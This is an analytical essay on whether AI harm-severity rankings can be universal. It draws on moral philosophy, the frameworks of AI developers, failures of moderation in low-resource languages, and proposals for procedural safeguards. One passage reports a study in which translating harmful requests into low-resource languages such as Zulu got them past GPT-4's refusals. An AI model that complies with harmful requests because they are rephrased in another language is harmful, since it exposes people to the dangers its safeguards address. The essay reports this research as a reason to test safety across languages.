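Mackie did not become a relativist, because he rejected the idea in step 4. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he held that moral claims assert objective facts and that all such claims are false, a view called error theory. Ridge, in *Reinventing Ethics*, describes this as the orthodox reading of Mackie, while *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* rejects it. Error theory implies that "religious insult is worse than fraud" and "fraud is worse than religious insult" are both false in every community. Disagreement therefore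 leads to relativism only if one also assumes that some rankings are correct.

The move from step 2 to step 3 is also weak. Mackie admitted that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists also disagree when their evidence is inadequate. He thought people disagree about morality because their ways of life differ. They approve of monogamy, for example, because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out, this could be true whether or not there are moral facts. A doctor's daughter may believe in vaccines only because of her upbringing, but vaccines still work. Mackie's explanation can at most remove one reason for believing in a correct ranking.

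Even step 2 is uncertain for dangers. In Sjöberg's Fresno survey, worldviews explained only 3.4% of the differences in how people judged risks. This gives Mackie's explanation little support, but it doesn't refute it, because a way of life includes more than a questionnaire can measure.

### Disagreements about facts and circumstances

Some disputes about danger come from mistaken beliefs or differences in exposure. These disputes give no reason to doubt that there is a correct ranking.

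The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, gives an example of a mistaken belief. In the 1950s, American shoe shops X-rayed customers' feet to check whether the shoes fitted. Epidemiologists later showed that such radiation is harmful, and the practice ended. Nobody would say that the X-rays were safe relative to 1950s culture.

Two communities can seem to disagree only because their circumstances differ. If religious insults start deadly riots only in community Y, both communities may be applying the same principle, that preventing deaths matters. Mackie recognised that one principle can produce different rules in different conditions, but he played down the importance of this point.

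Self-interest can distort judgements too. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed stricter limits on emissions from coke ovens at steel mills. Assessors working for the steel industry called the regulation unjustified, although the agency's upper estimate of the risk was one extra cancer per thousand residents over their lifetimes. Shrader-Frechette replies that the government typically regulates any risk of death above one in a million. The assessors' ties to the industry are a reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Shrader-Frechette defends environmentalists on the same grounds, arguing that their fears may be justified even if they stem from hostility to industry.

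### Disagreements that survive full information

A relativist can accept all these examples and reply that some disputes would continue even if everyone knew the facts, reasoned well and had no personal stake. Philosophers call such disagreements radical. They matter because, if people can discover a correct ranking, those in the best position to discover it should eventually accept it.

One disagreement that might persist under ideal conditions is over how serious an insult is compared with violence. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed some of the violence among white Southerners in the United States to a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding regions, where a reputation for retaliation discouraged cattle thieves. John Doris and other philosophers argue that the difference between Southern and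 Northern attitudes would probably persist, because neither side seems to be missing any facts.

But the herding explanation also suggests a difference in exposure to danger, since hitting back may have protected a herder's family. If Southerners today still believe that an unanswered insult invites attack, they and Northerners disagree about a fact. If Southerners know that it doesn't and still think honour requires violence, the disagreement is about values. Even then, some philosophers would say that the Southerners haven't reflected enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is too early to estimate with confidence how much disagreement is radical, partly because philosophers haven't agreed on what counts as a shortcoming in someone's judgement.

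Radical disagreement might also support humility rather than relativism. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that people don't know a moral claim is true if someone else denies it and they have no more reason to think that person mistaken than themselves. By her principle, someone in X who meets an equally careful person from Y should be less sure of X's weights, but it doesn't follow that Y's weights are right for Y. McGrath's argument also applies only where opinion is fairly evenly divided, so it gives no reason to doubt that child exploitation is worse than clickbait.

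Relativism also has trouble explaining how X and Y can disagree at all. If "worse" means "worse by our standards", people in X can say that weapons help is worse than religious insult, people in Y can say the opposite, and both can be right. Some relativists answer that the conflict is between what people want, not what they believe. This is plausible for a shared metric, because X and Y want it to use different weights and can't both get their way.

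### Shrader-Frechette's middle position

Shrader-Frechette rejects two extreme views of risk. She calls Douglas and Wildavsky, the founders of the cultural theory of risk, cultural relativists because they wrote that "any form of life can be justified". She calls those at the other extreme, such as the engineers Chauncey Starr and Christopher Whipple, naive positivists. They believe experts can estimate risks without value judgements and then evaluate different risks by the same rule, for example that any risk below a certain probability is insignificant.

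She accuses Douglas and Wildavsky of contradicting themselves by claiming that no view of risk is better than another while treating environmentalists' fears as especially biased. She sees another contradiction in their denial that their book was relativist. Her more important objection is a practical one, that if every evaluation were equally good, a company could refuse to install pollution controls on the grounds that its own view of the danger was as valid as its neighbours'. Evidence can also show that some evaluations are wrong. After tests found that a plasticiser used in children's toys and pacifiers caused liver cancer in rats and mice, manufacturers could no longer justify using it.

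She argues against the positivists that scientists can't avoid value judgements, since they have to decide which data to collect and how to interpret them. A rule based only on probability also ignores consent and fairness. It would treat a one-in-a-million risk that a climber chooses the same as one that a factory imposes on a child.

Her own position, scientific proceduralism, holds that a risk evaluation can be objective without being value-free. To be objective, it has to predict and explain events well, and survive criticism from scientists and from the people who bear the risk. She adds that general principles are more certain than specific rules. One such principle might be that a risk is more acceptable the more the public consents to it.

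However, general principles leave many questions unanswered. She reports that American safety rules once implied spending $30,000 to save a car passenger's life and $5 million to save a steelworker's. If car passengers choose their risks more freely than steelworkers do, the principle about consent supports some difference, but it can't establish whether a ratio of 167 to 1 is too high.

Prediction can also test only part of a danger ranking. An experiment can show that a plasticiser causes cancer, but not whether religious insult should have 10% or 50% of the weight. Her method relies on criticism to set the weights, and critics from X and Y may start from different values. She gives good reasons to reject the idea that all rankings are equally good, but these don't show that only one is right.

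### Four positions on danger rankings

Objectivism holds that one ranking is correct for everyone, whether or not they accept it. People's moral views sometimes converge, which counts in its favour. Slavery, for example, was once intensely debated and is now much less controversial. Objectivism also explains how a whole society can be wrong, including one's own. The philosopher Derek Parfit added that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, so the lack of agreement so far shows little. But an objectivist still needs a way to find the correct weights, and no method is generally accepted.

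Under relativism, a ranking is correct only for a particular community. This can explain how careful, well-informed people in different places reach different conclusions without any of them being mistaken. It also gives a powerful community no grounds for calling its own customs universal truths. But a relativist has to say whose standards apply to whom. In the rating data described earlier, about 95% of the variation in raters' strictness was within cultural zones, so a zone's average may not represent the standards of many of its members.

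Value pluralism is the view that several rankings are reasonable, but not all of them. Life, privacy and honour may all matter without there being a fixed way to weigh one against another. This fits how people judge harms, since most are sure that child exploitation is worse than spam but far less sure how to compare fraud with exposing a secret. Some objectivists similarly hold that only some moral questions have a definite answer. One difficulty is that people often argue most fiercely and confidently about the questions that are supposed to have no single answer. If those questions really had none, competent people should notice this more often and hold back.

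The last position, which might be called conventionalism, is that no ranking is correct but people have good reasons to agree on one. Shrader-Frechette, who isn't a conventionalist, points out in reply to relativists that promises and contracts are morally binding even though people create them. In the same way, an agreed set of weights could bind everyone who accepted it. Mizzoni explains in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie* that Mackie thought moral thinking could succeed without objective values. But an agreement may reflect who had more bargaining power, and it is hard to see why it should bind people who had no part in it.

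### Rawls's overlapping consensus

People can also justify common rules to each other without first deciding which of these positions is true. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) describes how citizens with conflicting religions and philosophies could all support the same principles of justice. In Rawls's example, some citizens belong to a religion that teaches toleration, others follow the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a third group has no complete moral theory but believes that political values such as fairness normally outweigh competing ones. All three groups support the same basic liberties, each for its own moral reasons.

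Rawls distinguishes this from a modus vivendi, a truce that people keep only while it suits them. The test is whether they would still support the rules if they became powerful enough to ignore them. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, because both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy. A government today might support a rule that chatbots must not help track down dissidents, but only because its rivals have better surveillance tools. That would be a modus vivendi, and the government would probably abandon the rule once its own tools were better.

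An overlapping consensus doesn't require scepticism about moral truth. Rawls neither asserts nor denies that the shared principles are true, and leaves citizens to decide this for themselves. An objectivist and a conventionalist could therefore both join it.

The idea is harder to apply to the whole world. Rawls wrote about constitutional democracies and built his principles from ideas already present in their political culture. The world as a whole shares much less of such a culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he later extended his theory to the foreign policy of liberal societies, hoping for a peaceful and tolerant international order. That is a more modest aim than a common ranking of harms.

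Rawls allows that even people in a democracy may be able to resolve only a few questions of justice, and he advises them to concentrate on the most urgent. His advice fits a short list of protections better than a full set of severity weights. He also considers agreement on principles "worthless" without agreement on how to apply them and assess evidence. For a safety metric, everyone might accept that chatbots must not encourage violence, but this achieves little until raters share a rule for deciding which answers encourage it.

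### The human-rights minimum

Human rights are the most obvious candidate for a worldwide consensus, and several groups in the 1940s tried to find rights that people everywhere could accept. The American Law Institute (1945) appointed a committee of lawyers and political scientists representing most of the world's principal cultures to see whether they could agree on a list. In 1947, UNESCO consulted prominent thinkers about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted the next year. The UNESCO Courier (2018) names the novelist Aldous Huxley, the composer Arnold Schoenberg and the Indian politician Humayun Kabir among the contributors.

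Jacques Havet, who coordinated the project, thought the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches". That was generous, because many countries were still colonies, and UNESCO itself notes how many have gained independence since then. But a list's history doesn't settle whether people can justify it now. Someone may oppose torture because God made human beings in his image, because torture uses a person as a mere tool, or because it causes terrible suffering. All three reasons support the same rule, and none depends on how the list was made.

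A list of rights can help evaluators decide which harms a metric must include, and ScopeBench took some of its universal norms from human rights treaties. Such a list can also support a partial ranking. Rawls gives basic rights priority over the general good, so an evaluator who followed him would rank every harm that violates a basic right above every harm that doesn't. If three out of six harms violate basic rights, this rule reduces the number of possible rankings from 720 to 36.

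But this partial ranking isn't neutral. If helping someone make weapons threatens the right to life and religious insult violates no basic right, it rules out Y's ranking. People in Y could reply that contempt for the sacred does violate a right, or that rights shouldn't always come first. Unless their own beliefs give them reasons to accept putting rights first, they are not part of the consensus.

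### When two rights conflict

The remaining 36 rankings put the rights violations in different orders, and a list of rights doesn't settle which order is right. Rawls admits that even people who agree on the basic liberties will disagree about where one ends and another begins.

Suppose two communities, M and N, rank two harms: a chatbot revealing someone's medical history to their neighbours, and a chatbot helping a swindler steal a month of someone's income. People in M and N agree on how often each harm happens, how much the victims suffer and how long they take to recover, and the figures are the same in both places. M still ranks the exposure as worse, because people there think control over one's own secrets matters more than property, even when losing either causes the same distress. N ranks the theft as worse because it takes away what someone has worked for. The Universal Declaration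 of Human Rights protects both privacy and property, so each community can cite a right in support of its ranking.

Suppose M gives exposure 75% of the weight and N gives it 25%. Two AI systems, D and E, then get these scores, where lower is safer:

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes private facts | 4% | 2% |
| Helps with fraud | 2% | 5% |
| Score with M's weights | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Score with N's weights | 2.5 | 4.25 |

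E is safer if exposure gets more than 60% of the weight, and D is safer if it gets less. The four positions recommend different metrics:

| Position | Weights the metric should use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | The correct weights, as far as anyone can tell, in both communities | D or E, depending on which side of 60% the correct weight lies |
| Relativism | M's weights in M and N's in N | E is safer in M, D in N |
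| Pluralism | Every reasonable set of weights | No overall winner if M's and N's weights are both reasonable |
| Conventionalism | Weights that M and N have agreed on | With equal weights, D is safer (3.0 to 3.5) |

An objectivist who is unsure whether the correct weight is above or below 60% will publish a result that looks much like the pluralist's. A conventionalist has to give M a reason to accept equal weights, since M would prefer E. The reason might be that a common score is worth having, or that N concedes something on another harm.

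None of these differences matters if one system dominates the other, since it is then safer whichever position is correct.

The choice of position matters most when a community's ranking is cruel. Suppose a third community, K, sees nothing wrong with telling a husband that his wife secretly uses contraception, even though its people know that some of these women will be beaten. A relativist would have to give this harm no weight in K if K's standards imply that. A pluralist can count the beatings as a reason to exclude K's ranking, and an objectivist can call the ranking mistaken. A conventionalist can't say that K is mistaken, but the other communities can still refuse to sign an agreement that leaves these women unprotected.

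## What happens when one community's ranking becomes the standard

Communities M and N could negotiate over their weights, and the other communities could refuse to sign an agreement with K. Most people who use AI systems never get to do either, because a company, a consortium or a legislature has already decided which harms count. That decision can then spread worldwide without anyone having argued that it is right for everyone.

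### From a list to a standard

Once developers care about a score, its severity weights become incentives. Cutting a harm's failure rate by one percentage point improves the score in proportion to that harm's weight. With community X's weights, a one-point cut in the failure rate for weapons help improves the score six times as much as the same cut for religious insult.

Suppose the developer retrains system A, and help with weapons falls from 2% to 1% while religious insults rise from 10% to 14%. With X's weights, A's score improves from 2.8 to 2.6. With Y's weights, it worsens from 6.0 to 7.7. If the published metric uses only X's weights, buyers in Y will read that A has become safer.

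A harm that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, so reducing it doesn't improve the score. Developers may still work on it because they fear lawsuits or think it matters, but that work has to compete with work that shows up in the rankings. Yu and colleagues warn that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 170 test only for risks that the designers defined in advance, and only 72 explicitly state the limits of what they cover, so a buyer often can't tell what a good score leaves out.

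Buyers who can't test a model themselves ask for its safety grade, and regulators who need a definition of danger tend to adopt an existing one. After that, even developers who disagree with the ranking have to use it.

### The dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names the dangers that can stop the company from releasing a model. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

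| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Threshold for deaths | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | More than 50 deaths in one incident |
| Threshold for losses | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion in one incident |

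A danger qualifies for the first list if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, a way to measure the relevant capability, and a scenario that passes the severity threshold. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools available in 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

These criteria favour sudden disasters. A credit-scoring system that wrongly refused loans to a million market traders would do a lot of damage, but slowly, and a government could put it right. Lenders also turned people away unfairly long before 2021. Losses in rich countries also reach the dollar threshold more easily. Kenya's annual output is roughly $120 billion, so losing all of it would not amount to "hundreds of billions", although a collapse that bad would probably kill thousands of people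 and qualify because of the deaths.

OpenAI set a high bar for its three categories so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it covers many lesser harms with other safety measures. That is a reasonable way for one company to organise its work, but it becomes a problem if other people read the three categories as a complete list of what can go wrong with AI.

The people who choose the categories mostly work for OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders only advise. They include academics, independent experts, the industry's Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners, and the 2026 framework adds the European Commission and other government agencies.

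Developers also borrow from each other. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework and adopted reports that parallel Anthropic's. It credits METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with first proposing this kind of policy. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic's framework centred on weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, while Google DeepMind's covered those plus cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The similarity between the companies' lists is weak evidence that they are right, because the companies didn't draw them up independently.

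In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing its models specifically for persuasive ability, although recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A year later, OpenAI included the danger, now called "harmful manipulation", in its document for regulators because the EU code requires developers to assess it. But the requirement did not produce a test. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and defines no risk tiers for it, while each of the other three dangers has three. The company argues that monitoring after release works better here than testing beforehand.

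Definitions can also pass from companies to the documents that regulators read. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper tiers in the 2026 document repeat OpenAI's 2025 thresholds almost word for word. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the older framework, so these thresholds may soon change.

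### Failures of language and disputes over ranking

A system can fail to prevent a harm because its developers consider the harm minor, or because it doesn't understand the language. The two failures can look the same to the person harmed, but they need different remedies.

Chandran (2026), in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, an article for the news site Rest of World, gave examples of machine translation errors in Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In a passage quoted in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, smallpox became syphilis, gonorrhoea became diabetes, and "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". People in California also consider poisoning a patient a serious harm, so better Tigrinya data could fix these errors without any change in severity weights.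 Such data is scarce. According to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), most translation studies have used fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs.

Current systems make similar errors in other languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that Gemini translated a Dinka sentence about a patient's history of diabetes as a question about "the name you have been given in the sugar". These examples show how bad such errors can be, though not how common they are.

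A safety metric can confuse the two kinds of failure. Axadle's *Somali Was Deliberately Written Down; AI Is Learning It by Accident* reports that in a test called SomaliBench, one model refused all 100 harmful requests in English but only seven in Somali. The four models in the test mostly failed by answering in the wrong language, in broken sentences or about something else, though the refusal counts alone could be mistaken for a collapse of safeguards. The test was small, and one researcher translated and reviewed all the prompts. Evaluators could separate the causes by having bilingual people correct the language of an answer and then judge it again. If they still object to the corrected answer, the dispute is about harm.

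But whether anyone repairs a language failure does depend on priorities, as Facebook's record in Myanmar shows. In 2017 the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. The UN's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and the company conceded that it had not done enough to stop them. Facebook had already ranked hate speech and incitement as serious harms everywhere and prohibited them, but it spent very little on preventing them in Myanmar. According to Reuters, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese.

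TikTok's moderation in Kenya has a similar weakness. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20*, describes a moderator who spoke Amharic but had to review videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and he took it down if many people had reported it. AI does not yet solve this problem. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech*, found that language models detect hate speech less well in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya than in English.

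Pure disputes over ranking are harder to document. In these disputes, a developer understands a text correctly but considers it less harmful than the people affected do. The estimate that about 10% of rated items are culturally sensitive suggests that these disputes are common, but the best-known scandals are mainly about language and staffing. The Tigrinya errors are therefore the wrong evidence for critics to cite when they argue that Western values are built into AI safety. The errors do support a narrower complaint, that developers test thoroughly for the dangers they worry about but hardly test at all in some of the places where they sell their products.

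### Harmless speech blocked

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Colombian Facebook user posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a man on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software deleted it. A reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of material linked to criminal organisations, and the software removed every copy it found.

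The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, reports in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals, yet the image stayed in the bank. Meta's alarm had alerted its engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the image. Meta removed it from the bank only after the Board took up the case. The Board learned how many posts the error had affected in total, but Meta barred it from publishing the number.

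Meta admitted that the cartoon broke none of its rules, so this was not a dispute over ranking either. It still shows how software can repeat one person's judgement across a whole platform. The mistake happened even though two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered the bank. Companies can also share such judgements. In a comment on the case, the American civil liberties group CDT (2022) pointed out that Meta shares a database of known terrorist content with other companies, although there is no evidence that the cartoon was in it. AI judges trained on a few raters' labels can spread a mistake in much the same way.

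### Misdirected effort and lost trust

A single standard can also send protection to the wrong places. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating people's exposure to a harm by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. The model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, however, sexual requests were more than 100 times as common (5.93% of queries compared with 0.05%). By this formula, the model would answer a prohibited sexual request in about 9 of every 1,000 queries, but one about self-harm in only about 1 of every 100,000. (The paper prints 1.2 per 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

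Weighting harms by severity could still justify working on self-harm first, because a single bad answer about it may lead to a death. But the ranking also depends on whose conversations the researchers count. If people in one country mostly ask a chatbot about loans or medicines, a developer who relied on another country's conversations would work on the wrong safeguards for them.

Rules written for one country may also depend on institutions that another lacks. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with weapons, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use a system. A welfare program that wrongly cuts off payments is a deployment risk, and it is much worse where people have no way to appeal. A transparency report protects people only if a court, regulator or newspaper acts on it, so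 a country without these could require the same reports without gaining that protection.

Loss of legitimacy is the least well documented consequence. Help Net Security's *AI security risks are also cultural and developmental* summarises a study by an international group of scholars, who argue that communities misrepresented by AI stop using digital systems or challenge their legitimacy, and that low trust weakens reporting. This is plausible, and the effect would reinforce itself, since a moderation system that relies on complaints works worse when people stop complaining. But the summary gives no measurements of how much trust a community loses or why. People may also stop trusting a system because it handles their language badly, whatever they think of its rules.

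### "AI safety on whose terms?"

In 2023, as governments were founding the first AI safety institutes, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked who was setting the field's priorities. Their *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", observed that companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson considered the technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. On this view, a better model can't fix a welfare program that gives people no way to appeal its decisions.

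The dispute is partly about the meaning of "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the simple definition that any work to prevent harm from AI belongs to the field, and finds that it conflicts with how many researchers describe their goal, which is to prevent catastrophes from future systems. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* reports a more hostile suggestion, that the term refers to a well-funded, well-connected community rather than a concept. Americans disagree among themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with a California bill that focused on catastrophes.

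Decolonial critics go further and argue that the unequal relations of the colonial period still shape whose knowledge counts, so adding a few members to a committee would change little. In an event transcript published by Brookings (2025), one speaker said that "the very idea of safety has been colonized" and asked who was meant to be safe, from what, and where. The speaker named rising seas and vanished species as the urgent dangers. AILuminate leaves out environmental harm, so someone with this ranking would learn little from its grades.

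These critics are right that a small group drew up the lists, but that doesn't make the lists wrong, and the same is true of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A ban on helping with bioweapons may be justified even if only Californians wrote it. The criticism is stronger when applied to what the lists leave out, because people are unlikely to list a harm they have never encountered.

Since 2023 the argument has moved from journals into diplomacy. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records a meeting of safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Orembo reports that a Pakistani delegate objected there that a few countries and companies write the safety standards, and that Costa Rica's science minister argued that evidence about AI's risks will be concentrated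 in the same places as AI infrastructure. The UN's new scientific panel found that the risks fall disproportionately on the Global South. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes a network that research institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America founded to evaluate AI in local conditions. One example from the launch was a model that translated the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking as "thrown away water".

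### The case for common standards

Some dangers spread beyond the country that tolerates them. Suppose nine countries allow chatbots to help with at most 1% of bioweapon requests, and a tenth allows up to 40%. The average limit is 4.9%, but someone planning an attack will use the tenth country's version, and a disease released there can spread to the other nine. Abungu's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* discusses poorer countries' own reasons to care about such dangers.

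Languages create the same kind of loophole. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got harmful requests past GPT-4 less than 1% of the time in English, but 79% of the time when they could try several languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Newer models may resist better. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some dangerous knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so tests in English alone may understate what a model can reveal. People who fear catastrophes and people who want better protection for African languages therefore both have reason to ask for tests in languages other than English.

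Critics can accept all this and reply that it justifies common limits only for dangers that cross borders, not a common weight on bad manners. But it isn't always clear which dangers cross borders, since even a religious insult can do harm abroad. Cartoons of Muhammad in a Danish newspaper led to deadly protests in several other countries in 2006.

A second argument is that local exemptions can protect governments that harm their own people. A ministry that wants chatbots to help it find dissidents may call surveillance a local value, which is scope deflation that serves the government. In the Colombian case, a common rule helped the government's critics. The Oversight Board defended the cartoon by appealing to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which political speech has heightened protection. If Colombia's police had influenced a purely local standard, it might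 have kept the image banned.

But governments also sit on international bodies, and powerful ones can keep their own practices off a global list, so universal rules don't guarantee protection against this kind of abuse. It would help to require that a request for an exemption have support from the people the exemption would leave less protected, not just from their government. In countries where those people can't speak freely, evaluators should refuse the exemption.

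The third argument is that separate standards are expensive. Each one needs its own prompts, raters and inspectors, and a small developer facing fifty tests may stay out of small markets. Orembo doubts that all 54 African countries could build their own testing institutions and proposes a regional one under the African Union. If countries recognise each other's certificates, separate standards also let a developer get certified in the most lenient country and sell in all the others.

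Defenders of local standards can answer that shopping for certificates works only where countries accept foreign ones, and that a country could refuse them for the harms it has added. Countries can also share software and prompts while publishing separate scores. Ireri (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, recommends open tools, tiered testing and shared methods for evaluators with few resources. Sharing lowers the cost but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to recruit and pay raters in each place.

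### Procedural safeguards

When people disagree about the right weights, the number of seats each side gets on the body that sets them can decide which system wins. If the body averages X's and Y's weights in proportion to their seats, system B comes out ahead once Y holds more than about 18% of the seats. On a body of twelve, a third seat for Y would change the winner from A to B. Whoever allocates the seats should therefore have to give reasons in public, and members with a financial interest in a system should not vote on weights that affect its score.

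Seats on a standards body do little for members who have no evidence to present. Orembo argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own safety evidence, as well as representation in existing bodies. A standards body could pay for local studies before it votes, including studies of harms that aren't yet on its list.

The body that sets the standard should publish its weights, the harms it considered and rejected, and where its raters came from. Anyone could then recalculate the scores with other weights. Developers would also learn which failures lower their scores most, but they could largely work this out from a series of scores anyway. Evaluators can keep the test prompts secret to make it harder to train for the test.

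Appeals should be open to users as well as developers, because a developer has no reason to contest a label that makes its system look safe. They also have to lead to a correction. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta review any banked image whose removals users often overturn on appeal, set a time limit for taking harmless images out of the bank, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta reported in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was in the early stages of testing a tool to find such errors from appeals. A simple rule might have been enough, such as reviewing the cartoon after five successful appeals in a row instead of waiting for 215. If reviewers wrongly reversed 10% of correct removals, five successful appeals in a row would occur by chance only once in 100,000 cases.

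Weights also need a fixed revision date. OpenAI reviews its tracked dangers "periodically or when we learn significant new information", which leaves the timing to the company. With a fixed date, people who want a harm added know when to bring their evidence, and the body that sets the weights has to defend the ones it keeps. Revision makes scores harder to compare over time, because new weights can raise a system's score even if the system hasn't changed. For one round after each revision, evaluators should publish every score under both the old and new weights.
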